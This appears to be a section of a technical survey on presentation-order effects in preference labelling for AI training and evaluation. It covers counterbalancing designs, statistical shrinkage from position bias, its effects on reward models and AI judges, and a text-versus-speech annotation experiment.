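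Studies of AI judges use different rules to combine the judge's two answers into one label. In *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), a system won a comparison only if the judge preferred it in both orders, and every other result counted as a tie. The 500 comparisons took 1,000 calls to the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes a looser rule that counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

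The strict rule would produce many ties with human annotators. Annotators were 68% consistent in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. At that rate, the rule would turn about a third of pairs into ties even if order had no effect.

### Latin squares and Williams designs

Sometimes annotators rate several responses one after another. Four responses can appear in 24 different orders, but a Latin square balances their positions with only four. It is a grid in which each response appears once in every row and once in every column. Each row is the order that one annotator sees, and each column is a position:

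| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each response appears once in each position, so an advantage for any position helps all four equally. But response 2 comes immediately after response 1 in three of the four rows, and response 1 never comes immediately after response 2. If response 1 is excellent, response 2 may look worse by comparison to three of the four annotators.

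Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, explained how to balance the preceding item as well as the position. His design for four items is:

| Order | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1 2 4 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
| 2 3 1 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| 3 4 2 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| 4 1 3 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

The right-hand column contains each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours once. The design is also a Latin square, since each response appears once in every position.

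The first row of the square alternates between low and high numbers, here 1, 2, 4, 3. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with 4 wrapping round to 1. The steps between neighbours in the first row are +1, +2 and +3, because going from 4 to 3 is the same as adding 3 and wrapping round. These steps are all different, and each one starts once from each response across the four rows, so every ordered pair of neighbouring responses appears exactly once.

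The method fails for three responses, because the steps +1 and +2 add up to 3 and lead back to the response that started the row. For an odd number of items n, Williams's designs therefore need 2n orders instead of n. Three responses need all six possible orders, and five need ten. To keep the balance, the number of annotators must be a multiple of the number of orders.

Williams designs balance only which response comes immediately before each one, so the response two places back can still influence a rating. The first response in each order also has nothing before it. *Change-over designs* (1970) describes a variant that repeats the last item of each order, so that every item also follows itself once. An analyst can then estimate item quality and carry-over independently. With four responses, every annotator would have to give a fifth rating, and people would notice that they had just rated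 the same text.

Different counterbalancing designs can put each task in each position equally often, so position counts alone don't show which design a study used. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), an evaluation of conversational voice agents, had 18 participants do three tasks, and each task came in each position six times. Those counts could come from three orders used six times each or from all six possible orders used three times each. Only the design with all six orders would also balance how often each task came right after each of the others.

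Counterbalancing designs are more useful for larger sets. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams design to vary the order of ten therapeutic approaches in prompts to AI models, using ten of about 3.6 million possible orders. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people rated responses from ten models in an order set by a balanced Latin square. *PANEL* (2026), an open-source platform for evaluations, can assign balanced random, blocked or counterbalanced orders when participants rate one item at a time.

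### Pairs drawn from several responses

Comparing responses in pairs takes many more judgements as the number of responses grows. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* gives the number of judgements for n items as n(n − 1) if every pair appears in both orders, and half that if each pair appears once. Five responses therefore need 20 judgements if pairs appear in both orders, or 10 if they appear once.

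Ten comparisons are enough to put each of five responses in each slot equally often, although each pair is then shown in only one order. *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* arranges the 20 ordered comparisons of five items in four sets of five. If the responses are numbered 0 to 4 and the one in the first slot is written first, one set is 01, 12, 23, 34 and 40, in which each response comes first once and second once. Adding 02, 13, 24, 30 and 41 completes the ten pairs, and each response then comes first twice and second twice.

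PRIMEAPE had five responses to each instruction, so it could have used this arrangement to make each model Response A equally often. The balance is exact only when the number of responses is odd. With four, each response appears in three pairs, so it must be in one slot twice and the other once.

### The order of comparisons in a session

Researchers usually give each annotator a different random sequence to deal with practice, fatigue and carry-over. Over many annotators, each comparison appears early about as often as it appears late. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people each judged 20 randomly selected tasks in random order.

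Random blocks prevent the most lopsided sequences. Suppose a session contains 20 pairs about coding and 20 about personal advice. A full shuffle might put most of the coding pairs near the end, when the annotator is tired. The developer can make four blocks of ten, with five pairs of each kind in every block, and shuffle the pairs within each block. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, each block was a whole task. Half of the participants solved problems before grading solutions, and the other half graded first.

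Some studies also restrict which comparisons can appear one after another. In *LLMAdBench*, each advertisement appeared in four versions of a response, which gave six pairs to compare. The software shuffled each annotator's pairs but never showed the same advertised entity in consecutive questions.

The psychologist R. T. Ross published sequences for paired comparisons in 1934 that do this systematically. Cloete, Cloete and von Gadow, in *An algorithm for presenting pairs in optimum orders*, list their two properties. Each item returns only after as many other pairs as possible, and it appears equally often on the left and on the right. This sequence for five responses has both:

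1–2, 5–3, 4–1, 3–2, 4–5, 1–3, 2–4, 5–1, 3–4, 2–5

No response appears in two consecutive pairs, and each appears twice on the left and twice on the right. If software shuffled the same ten pairs, about six of the nine transitions between pairs would repeat a response.

Because the sequence is fixed, every annotator would start with the same pair. To avoid this, the software can number the responses at random for each annotator. The R package *ross* (Zieffler, Karl and Cabrera, 2019) produces these sequences and can also select a subset of the pairs when there are too many for one person.

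Ross's sequences suit evaluations in which labellers compare the same few responses many times. They make little difference to a training set in which each pair of responses is for a different prompt, because labellers rarely see the same response again.

### What published studies report

Eleven human comparisons from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how their researchers describe the presentation order. They are not a representative sample, and most are evaluations rather than training sets. In five of the eleven, the researchers write only that they randomised the order. One is *PATS* (2026), in which at least three teachers compared each pair of tutoring dialogues. Another is *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), in which six annotators compared images. The other three are *LLMAdBench*, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*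 and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), in the last of which 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones from online platforms.

"Randomised" can mean that the presentation order is drawn separately for each annotator, or drawn once per item and used for all annotators. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses the phrase "randomized for each example", and *Too Good to Be Real?* uses "randomized at the item level". Both phrases suggest a single draw per item, but they could describe either procedure.

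Two of the eleven are clearer. De Langis and colleagues randomised the slots on every trial, and Broukhim and colleagues counterbalanced them.

The remaining four leave more doubt. *EmoStance* (2026) reports 800 judgements by 20 annotators and describes the response order as "anonymized", but hiding which system wrote each response doesn't balance how often each system's response comes first. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) showed each of six annotators both model pairs and both kinds of prompt, but randomised the response order for only half of the assignments. If the other half all had the same order, one model in each pair would have come first about 75% of the time.

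The PRIMEAPE team gave no rule for which response became A, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives none in its description of the human task. The second study compared responses written with and without access to a user's memories. In both of its printed examples, the response without memory is A. This is weak evidence of a fixed order, because two examples would match half the time if the order were random. If the order was fixed, the measured difference between memory and no memory includes any advantage a response gets from being labelled A or B. The study's AI judge, by contrast, scored 291 pairs in both orders.

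*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, reports a low position bias because the average preference was close to zero relative to its standard deviation. But an average can be small by that measure and still reflect a real lean. If the standard deviation were 2 points, an average of 0.1 across 10,000 pairs would be five standard errors from zero. The paper offers much the same explanations for its slight remaining lean as its predecessor did, uneven sampling and annotator bias. Showing each model equally often in both slots would have ruled out uneven sampling.

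Xu and colleagues found that their own study had always shown the correct answer as Option 1 for questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The source data listed the answers that way, and their interface kept the order. Participants chose Option 1 in 38.2% of cases on these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions with randomised options. The researchers treat the difference as a sign of position bias, but participants who knew the answer would also have chosen Option 1.

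### When randomisation is enough

Randomisation and counterbalancing give the same result on average, but they differ in how unevenly the slots can be split by chance. Suppose annotators compare models A and B, which are equally good, and choose the first response 56% of the time, so D is 0.12. The table gives the range that would contain about 95% of datasets, and the ordinary margin of error if each coin toss sets the order for one judgement.

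| Coin tosses | Share with A first | Largest usual error from uneven slots | Ordinary margin of error in A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–72% | 2.6 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 40–60% | 1.2 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0.4 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 0.1 points | 1 point |

Both errors shrink at the same rate as the study grows, so exact balance is no more important in a small study than in a large one when the order is randomised separately for each judgement. Counterbalancing reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a proportion equal to D², which is 1.4% here, so 986 balanced judgements give the same precision as 1,000 with randomised order. If annotators chose the first response 75% of the time, D would be 0.5 and the reduction would be 25%.

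Chance imbalance in order matters more when many people see each pair in the same order. Suppose 50 annotators judge each of 20 pairs, and one coin toss per pair sets the order for all 50. The 1,000 judgements have an ordinary margin of error of about 3 points, but because there are only 20 coin tosses, an uneven split between the two orders can add an error of up to 2.6 points. Recruiting more annotators would reduce the margin of error but not this added error. Showing each pair to 25 people in each order would remove the added error without requiring more judgements.

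## What does counterbalancing leave behind, and what reaches the trained model?

Suppose responses X and Y are equally good and each comes first in half of the comparisons. With an order term of δ, X's win rate is σ(δ) when it comes first and σ(−δ) when it comes second. These rates add up to 1, so X wins half of the comparisons overall, whatever δ is. If δ is 0.25, for example, X wins 56% of the time when first and 44% when second.

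A better response also keeps its lead. If X is better by d, its win rate averaged over the two orders is

½[σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)].

The average is above 50% if σ(d + δ) is greater than 1 − σ(d − δ), which equals σ(δ − d). Because σ is an increasing function, this holds when d + δ is greater than δ − d, which is true for any positive d. In a balanced design, even a strong order effect of this kind can't put the worse response ahead, except by chance.

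### Why quality gaps look smaller

Order still shrinks the measured lead. Suppose d and δ are both 1. X wins 88.1% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 69.0%. Without an order effect it would win 73.1%. Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the 69.0% gives a quality gap of 0.80 instead of 1. The average falls because win rates rise more slowly as they approach 100%, so coming first adds 15 points to X's win rate while coming second takes away 23.

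Liu and colleagues derived a simple formula for this shrinkage while developing OSCAR, a method for ranking AI models from the verdicts of AI judges. It applies when the responses are close in quality. The slope of σ at any point z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so at a gap of zero both halves of the average have a slope of σ(δ)σ(−δ). The net first-slot preference, D, is σ(δ) − σ(−δ), and the two terms add up to 1. This makes σ(δ) equal to (1 + D)/2 and σ(−δ) equal to (1 − D)/2, so the slope is

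σ(δ)σ(−δ) = (1 − D²)/4.

Without an order effect, D is zero and the slope is 1/4, so the order effect multiplies the slope by 1 − D². Both curves pass through 50% at a gap of zero, so for small gaps the log-odds shrink by about the same factor, and a gap of d looks like a gap of about d(1 − D²).

When δ is 1, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79, close to the 0.80 in the example. Large gaps shrink by a smaller proportion. With the same δ, a gap of 3 appears as 2.61.

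In an example from Liu and colleagues, a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, so D is 0.8. Its sensitivity (how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality) then appears to be about 36% of the true value. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders doesn't correct this, because the average follows the same flattened curve.

Adding an order term to the model corrects the fitted gap but can't recover the information lost to the order effect. In a balanced design, measuring a small gap to a given precision takes 1/(1 − D²) times as many comparisons as it would without an order effect. That is 2.8 times as many when D is 0.8, but 1.6% more when δ is 0.25.

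Unbalanced orders can make the shrinkage much worse. In another calculation by Liu and colleagues, δ is 1 and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. The fitted sensitivity is 0.528 times the true value, compared with about 0.8 for balanced orders.

Equal slot counts across a whole dataset are not enough to prevent this. Suppose the new model's response comes first in all the close pairs and second in all the lopsided ones. If there are as many close pairs as lopsided ones, each model comes first equally often, but the new model still gains because the first slot changes more verdicts in close pairs.

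### The test on AI judges

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on a published set of verdicts by 18 AI judges on 990 questions. They used 594 of the questions to estimate each judge's order effect and the scores of the models being compared. They used another 198 to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once without an order term and once with the order effect they had already measured. If the formula is right, the first estimate divided by the second should equal 1 − D².

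The prediction came close for the 15 judges with a finite ratio above zero. The observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08), and the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.99. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the model included order. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the three judges left out, picked the first response more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pairs in both orders, so its verdicts contained almost no information about quality.

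Ignoring order also affected a ranking based on the AI judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. The model claude-v1 ranked ahead of GPT-4 when the ranking was calculated without an order term. Adding the term moved GPT-4 to first place, where it also ranked in 1,689 human votes on the same responses.

All the annotators in the sensitivity test were AI models, and many had far stronger order effects than researchers have found in people. But the formula applies to any annotator, human or AI, whose log-odds of choosing the first response are d + δ.

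An annotator who judges on quality 80% of the time and otherwise clicks left doesn't fit that description. Small gaps then keep only 80% of their size, because a fifth of the labels contain no information about quality. D is 0.2, so the formula's factor of 1 − D² would give 96%, but the correct factor for this kind of annotator is 1 − D.

### How much shrinkage to expect from people

The table applies both factors to first-slot or second-slot shares of the sizes that have come up so far.

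| Share for the favoured slot | Where a share of this size appeared | D, ignoring its sign | Gap left if order shifts every judgement | Gap left if some clicks are automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | Gallup telephone surveys | 0.02 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 53% | HelpSteer2-Preference, without ties | 0.06 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 58% | Two-answer experiment on Mechanical Turk | 0.16 | 97% | 84% |
| 64% | Top of the range in PRIMEAPE | 0.28 | 92% | 72% |
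| 90% | Liu and colleagues' example | 0.80 | 36% | 20% |

The estimates in the human rows are rough because those studies mixed close and lopsided pairs, so the preference between equally good responses could be stronger than the share suggests. In HelpSteer2-Preference and PRIMEAPE, the lead may not come from order at all. Even so, if order only shifts people's judgements slightly, most of these shares imply a loss of a few per cent or less. The loss is larger if the same shares come from a few people who don't read the responses.

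Differences between annotators add to the shrinkage, because the shrinkage depends on the average of D² across annotators. Suppose half the annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 75% of the time and the other half choose the second 75% of the time. Overall, each position is chosen 50% of the time, but D² is 0.25 for every annotator, so small quality gaps shrink by a quarter.

Uniform shrinkage does little harm to a ranking because it reduces all the gaps together. Reward scores have no fixed unit anyway. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and they caution that a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

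Shrinkage can be misleading when it varies between topics. If annotators rely on order more when a topic is unfamiliar, responses about tax law will seem closer in quality than equally different responses about cooking. With a D of 0.3 for tax law and 0.1 for cooking, a small gap in quality would keep 91% of its size for tax law and 99% for cooking.

### Labels that come from one order

Counterbalancing evens out presentation order across a set of labels, but it can't correct any single label. Suppose X is slightly worse than Y, with a d of −0.1, and δ is 0.25. X wins 54% of the time when it comes first and 41% when it comes second. If only one annotator judges this pair and sees X first, that annotator is more likely than not to pick the worse response.

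When two responses are equally good, a modest order effect (δ = 0.25) means that swapping their positions would change about one choice in eight, assuming the annotator's judgement otherwise stayed the same. A balanced average does not show these changes, but they do limited damage because the label on two equally good responses would be arbitrary anyway.

Collecting one label in each order reveals some of these cases but doesn't resolve them. In the example with a d of −0.1, two independent annotators who saw opposite orders would disagree 51% of the time, both choose Y 27% of the time, and both choose X 22% of the time. It is reasonable to record such a disagreement as a tie, but it would take many more labels to show that Y is slightly better.

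The effect of the remaining errors depends on how developers use the labels. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. They cancel less reliably in a small test set, or when a developer adapts a model to one person using a few dozen of that person's choices.

### When the slot helps one response more than another

X and Y may not gain equally from coming first, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. A response that opens with a clear summary might influence how annotators read the other response, while one that saves its best example for the end might gain little from being first.

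Let δ_X be the advantage X gets from coming first, and δ_Y the advantage Y gets. X's log-odds of winning are then d + δ_X when it comes first and d − δ_Y when it comes second. Averaging these gives

d + ½(δ_X − δ_Y),

so half of the difference between the two advantages ends up in the quality gap. Suppose the responses are equally good, δ_X is 0.5 and δ_Y is 0.1. X wins 62% of the time when first and 48% when second. The analyst would estimate a quality gap of 0.2 and an order term of 0.3, and these figures would fit the data perfectly. More annotators in a perfectly balanced design would only make the wrong answer more precise.

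The right answer is harder to determine, because anyone comparing two responses has to read them in some order. One check is to have one group rate X and a separate group rate Y. This is also closer to ordinary use of an AI system, where most users see only one response.

Order effects can also be stronger for responses from some sources than from others. Żatuchin found a clear case in the experiment where AI models chose between descriptions written by people and by models, with every pair shown in both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B judged pairs that included its own product descriptions, its verdicts followed position on 72% of items, against 26% in the comparisons Żatuchin used as a reference. Llama's own text won 20 points less often than in those comparisons, suggesting a bias against its own writing. On items where the verdict was the same in both orders, the difference was 2 points in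 favour of its own text.

Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, showed the reverse: it seemed to favour its own product descriptions by 12 points, but the difference almost disappeared on the items with consistent verdicts. Discarding inconsistent items leaves mostly pairs with an obvious winner, so it isn't a neutral correction. Still, the two cases show that balanced orders can create a false difference between sources. A similar problem would arise with people if they relied on order more when reading one model's responses than another's.

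### Asymmetric carry-over

Counterbalancing also assumes that whatever people take from the first item to the second has the same effect in both directions. *Carryover Effects*, a statistics teaching page, gives a simple example with average scores under two conditions, A1 and A2:

| Condition | Given first | Given second |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 10 |
| A2 | 5 | 7 |

Both conditions gain 2 points from coming second, so A1 leads by 3 in either position and on average. A companion page, *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, compares reading the names of colours with naming colours. Practice or boredom from one task would probably affect the other to a similar extent, so counterbalancing can deal with it.

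Now suppose A2 gains 4 points instead of 2 from following A1, so it scores 9 when shown second. A1 still leads by 3 when we compare the scores each answer gets when shown first, but by only 1 when we compare the scores each gets when shown second. The balanced average gives a lead of 2, which matches neither comparison.

AI responses could easily produce this pattern when annotators rate each one as soon as they finish reading it. Suppose response X explains that a popular home remedy is dangerous, while Y recommends the remedy. An annotator who reads Y first may not know about the danger and may rate Y 80, while one who has just read X may rate Y 50. If X gets 80 in either position, its lead is zero when Y is read first and 30 points when X is read first, so its average lead across the two orders is 15. Asking annotators to choose between the responses after reading both would help, because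 they would all know about the danger by then.

The psychologists Poulton and Freeman described the problem in 1966, in *Unwanted asymmetrical transfer effects in balanced experimental designs*. Poulton later concluded that researchers should ordinarily avoid testing the same people in every condition, or should support the results with separate groups. Greenwald (1976) accepted that one treatment can alter the effect of another but questioned such a general rule. He discussed how to design the procedure to reduce these effects, and when it might be appropriate to allow them.

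Whether an order effect distorts preference labels depends on what the labels are for. An annotator who learns from response X that response Y is dangerous makes a better-informed judgement, which the developer may well want. But if the aim is to predict how users react to Y on its own, the same knowledge distorts the label.

People can carry strategies as well as facts from one task to the next. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* defines asymmetric transfer as taking a strategy from one condition into a later one where it is inappropriate. This transfer has the most effect when the conditions call for different strategies and alternate at random, so the researchers assigned a separate group of participants to each condition. Annotation sessions often mix tasks at random too. An annotator who catches an invented reference in one pair may start to check every reference, but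 seeing a pair with sound references doesn't make people stop checking. Shuffling the pairs spreads the extra checking evenly between the AI models but doesn't remove it.

Researchers sometimes choose not to counterbalance. In *The influence of error detection and error significance*, participants did a task both with and without rating their own accuracy. The researchers expected participants to keep evaluating themselves once they had started, so they always put the condition without ratings first. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of time on the task. A developer who wants to compare quick judgements with careful fact-checking faces the same choice, and could avoid it by using a separate group of annotators for each.

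Ratings of the first response in each pair offer a partial check, because the other response has not influenced them yet. If X leads Y by a different amount among first ratings than among second ratings, carry-over may be asymmetric. But each estimate uses only half the data, so a small study can easily miss a real difference. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that averaging the two estimates is safe.

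### Reward models that score one response at a time

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot represent which slot a response appeared in. If orders were balanced, the order effect reaches the model as label noise. With a d of 1 and a δ of 0.25, the better response wins 72.8% of the labels instead of 73.1%, so about three more labels per thousand favour the worse response. The model will learn slightly smaller score differences, but the noise does not push it towards any particular kind of response.

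If the order is unbalanced, the reward model can learn a false preference. Suppose one AI system always supplies the second response and annotators favour the second slot, with a δ of −0.25. When the two systems are equally good, the second one wins 56% of the labels. The reward model can't attribute this to the slot, so training will fit it using differences in the text. If the second system uses bullet points and the first writes paragraphs, the model can fit the labels by adding up to 0.25 to the score of any response with bullet points.

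The next stage of training could magnify the mistake, because it reinforces any change that raises the AI system's score, and adding bullet points would raise it almost every time.

The false credit grows with the imbalance. For equally good responses with the same δ:

| Share of pairs with the system in second place | Its share of wins | False credit in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
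| 60% | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 56.2% | 0.25 |

A 60:40 split causes a fifth of the error that a fixed order does. The same kind of error can occur within a single system if the software sorts responses by length or generation time, since either could correlate with style.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI system on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is open to the same error. Wang and colleagues point out that basic DPO corresponds to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. DPO increases the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and neither probability depends on the slots.

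Wang and colleagues weighted each preference by its strength during training, so a "slightly better" verdict counted a third as much as a "much better" one. This may reduce the influence of order if order mostly affects slight preferences. The improvement they reported on RewardBench could have other causes, since strong preferences are also more reliable for reasons unrelated to order.

### Models that read both responses

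Other reward models take both responses together and predict which is better, so they have access to each response's position. If the second response wins 53% of the training labels, a pairwise model can reduce its errors slightly by favouring the second response. It can then repeat the annotators' order effect on new pairs, unlike a model that scores responses separately.

The usual remedy is swap augmentation. For each comparison, the developer adds a copy with the two responses exchanged and the label changed to match. If X comes first in the original and the first response is labelled the winner, then Y comes first in the copy and the second response is labelled the winner. Each position then has exactly half of the winning labels in the training data.

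Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise model that wrote a justification before its verdict, both with and without swapped copies of the training examples. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench with the copies and 86.8 without them. Nearly all of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where the score rose from 76.1 to 82.2, while scores on easier chat and reasoning each fell by about a point. The team thinks the copies probably helped by reducing position bias, but they also doubled the number of training examples, which could account for some of the improvement. Both versions scored below the team's Bradley-Terry models, which all scored at least 91.5.

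Adding swapped copies to the training data does not correct the human labels. If an annotator chose X only because it came first, the original and the copy both label X as better. The copy stops the model from learning to prefer a position, but the annotator's error about X remains in the data. If one AI system always came second during labelling, any undeserved credit it gained from that position remains too. For a reward model that scores responses separately, swapped copies only change how many times each comparison appears. Developers still have to balance the order of responses when they collect the labels.

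Balanced training data can also leave a pairwise model with an order effect. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained an AI judge on artificial comparisons with no human preferences. They randomised which slot held the better response and used equal numbers of examples in which A and B won. The judge was still more accurate on RewardBench when the better response always came second (91.1%) than when it always came first (85.5%). The balanced slot labels can't explain this lean towards the second response, which may have come from the language model the team started with or from the reasoning in the training examples.

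The same judge showed almost no net lean on HelpSteer2, where its accuracy was 71.6% in one order and 70.3% in the other. But only 60.6% of its verdicts were correct in both orders, so it was right in just one order for about 21% of pairs. Before training, that figure was about 18%, even though the judge was less accurate overall. The team allowed some randomness in the judge's answers on this test, so order did not cause all of these reversals.

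Some pairwise models still show large order effects. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the accuracy of several models on the same questions with the responses in different orders. On a test of following instructions, RRM-7B scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in another. The second score is worse than guessing, so order must have outweighed quality in many verdicts. The scores of two versions of RM-R1-7B changed by 10 to 12 points on another test. The paper's own model was much more stable. Its training included randomised response orders, but it also differed from the other models in other ways.

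Order effects also occur in reward models that compare videos. *AesRM* (2026) tested one such model, UniRM, and found that swapping the order of a pair reversed its preference in 29.9% of cases on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. A model's order effect therefore varies with the material, as it does for people, and a low figure on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

Randomising orders in training seems to help only partly. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) studied language models that sort search results. Accuracy fell as relevant results moved from the first input position to the last. Training on randomly reordered lists reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Sorting a long list is harder than comparing two responses, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

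Some developers train for consistency directly. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a reward model that learns partly from the agreement among its own answers. Its evaluation counts a verdict as correct only if the model reaches it in both orders, so a model can't get credit just for favouring the slot that happens to hold the better response. The paper reports a substantial reduction in position bias.

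Developers can also use both orders when the model's verdicts guide further training. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare each pair of responses in both orders, and trains the system only on pairs where the two verdicts agree. This filter removes many of the closest pairs, but it prevents a fixed preference for one position from determining which response the system learns to imitate. It can't remove errors the judge learned from its training labels, because the judge will repeat them in either order.

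## Why does order matter differently when responses are heard?

Annotators can glance back and forth between two written responses, but they have to hear two spoken ones one after the other. Software can therefore control and record the order in which they hear spoken responses. With written responses, the developer usually knows which one was on the left but not which one the annotator read first.

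Developers therefore have to assign the order of audio responses, store it with the label and include it in the analysis. The most direct evidence on its effect comes from the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, in which people read or heard the same responses. The second response had a small advantage in both formats.

### Reading order and listening order

Text labels can look free of order effects simply because annotators read in different orders. Suppose annotators favour whichever of two equally good responses they read last, by 55% to 45%. If 70% of them read the left response first and 30% read the right one first, the right side ends up ahead by

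(0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 4 percentage points.

If half the readers start on each side, the two sides win equally often, even though reading order affects each judgement as much as before. When software always plays the clip in the first slot first, the slot counts show the full 10-point effect. An order effect that appears in audio but not in side-by-side text is therefore weak evidence that order influences listeners more than readers.

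There are also reasons to expect a real difference. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) describes speech as serial and transient. The main voice in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment spoke about 158 words a minute, so a 400-word response would last more than two and a half minutes, and checking a detail would mean replaying part of it. Cho and colleagues had people rate GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, as text or as synthetic speech, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, and ease of understanding fell from 1.84 to 1.77, while helpfulness stayed at 1.95. Listeners mostly objected that answers were too long and too full of information. The survey didn't test order, but answers like these would also be hard to remember.

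Listeners also can't skim. In one of Broukhim and colleagues' comparisons, the user wanted something lighter to watch, and one response followed its recommendation with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers scored that response 68.4 out of 100 and the other 66.4, while listeners scored it 33.7 and the other 75.2. The researchers suggest that readers could skip the extra text but listeners had to hear it. This was among the three largest disagreements between readers and listeners in 100 prompts, and most differences were much smaller.

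If an interface has two play buttons, the listener may start with either clip, so the label "Model A" identifies a clip's position on the screen but not when it was heard. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesisers in Indian languages, describes raters who listened to two randomised samples, labelled Model A and Model B, before choosing. To find out whether people favour the sample they hear last, an analyst would need a log of what each rater played and when.

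Cho and colleagues collected 20,000 comparisons of spoken responses, in which annotators had to hear both responses in full. They randomised the order to minimise bias from listening order. Counting how often the response heard second won would show whether listeners had such a bias.

### The experiment on text and speech

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses from AI models, and had the speech synthesiser Kokoro read the responses in a single female voice. They made sure a quarter of the exchanges had responses of very different lengths. They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to text and half to audio. Twelve people failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical response to a coherent one. That left 48 readers and 46 listeners, who judged 20 pairs each, apart from four readers who stopped early. Each response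 received about nine ratings in each format.

Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text and received the two responses one at a time, in counterbalanced order. Listeners had to play each clip to the end before replaying it, while readers could re-read. After rating both responses from 1 to 100, participants chose one or called a tie.

The regression coefficient for order was −2.61 (95% confidence interval −4.65 to −0.58, p = .012). The variable is called "presented first", so the negative sign means that responses scored lower when they came first. The difference is 2.6 points if the variable is coded 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, but 5.2 points if it is coded 1 and −1.

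The width of the published interval fits 0/1 coding better than −1/1 coding. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.0. With 920 audio comparisons and about 19 points of unexplained variation in the ratings, a 0/1 variable should have a standard error of roughly 0.9, and a −1/1 variable about half that.

The model uses audio as its baseline, so 2.6 points is the estimate for speech. For text, the model adds another 0.51 points, which gives 3.1. The coefficients imply these average ratings for a response of average length:

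| Format | Presented first | Presented second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 72.2 | 74.8 | 2.6 |
| Text | 65.5 | 68.6 | 3.1 |

These differences are small compared with the gap between the two ratings when people chose a winner, which averaged 27.9 points for listeners and 41.7 for readers. When people called a tie, the ratings still differed by 3.9 points in audio and 3.3 in text.

Swapping the order of two spoken responses raises one rating by 2.6 points and lowers the other by the same amount, so the gap between them changes by 5.2 points. That is less than a fifth of the average winning gap but more than the average gap in a tie. In text, a swap changes the gap by 6.2 points, or about 15% of the average winning gap. Order may therefore affect listeners' choices slightly more than readers', even though its estimated effect on ratings is smaller, because listeners choose a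 winner at smaller rating gaps.

Listeners also rated each clip's sound quality. In a model of the audio data alone, the second response's advantage was 2.63 points, which fell to 2.28 (p = .015) when the model included these ratings. The second clips can't have been better recordings, because counterbalancing made them, on the whole, the same recordings as the first ones. More likely, hearing a clip second also led listeners to rate its sound slightly higher. If so, adjusting for sound quality removes part of the order effect, and 2.63 is the better estimate of its total size.

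### Replays

In 214 of the 920 audio trials (23.3%), the listener went back to the first clip after finishing the second, so the second clip was not always the last one heard.

This could hide part of the effect. Suppose the advantage goes to whichever clip the listener heard last, and every replay ended with the first clip. The second clip would then have the advantage in 76.7% of trials and the first clip in 23.3%. To produce an average of 2.6 points, the advantage would have to be

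2.61 / (0.767 − 0.233) ≈ 4.9 points.

If replaying the first clip cancels the advantage without reversing it, the advantage in the other trials is 2.61 / 0.767, or about 3.4 points. If replaying makes no difference, the advantage stays at 2.6 points.

Comparing trials with and without replays would help to choose between these possibilities, but it would not settle the question. People probably replay responses when they find the choice difficult, so the trials with replays would also tend to be the harder ones.

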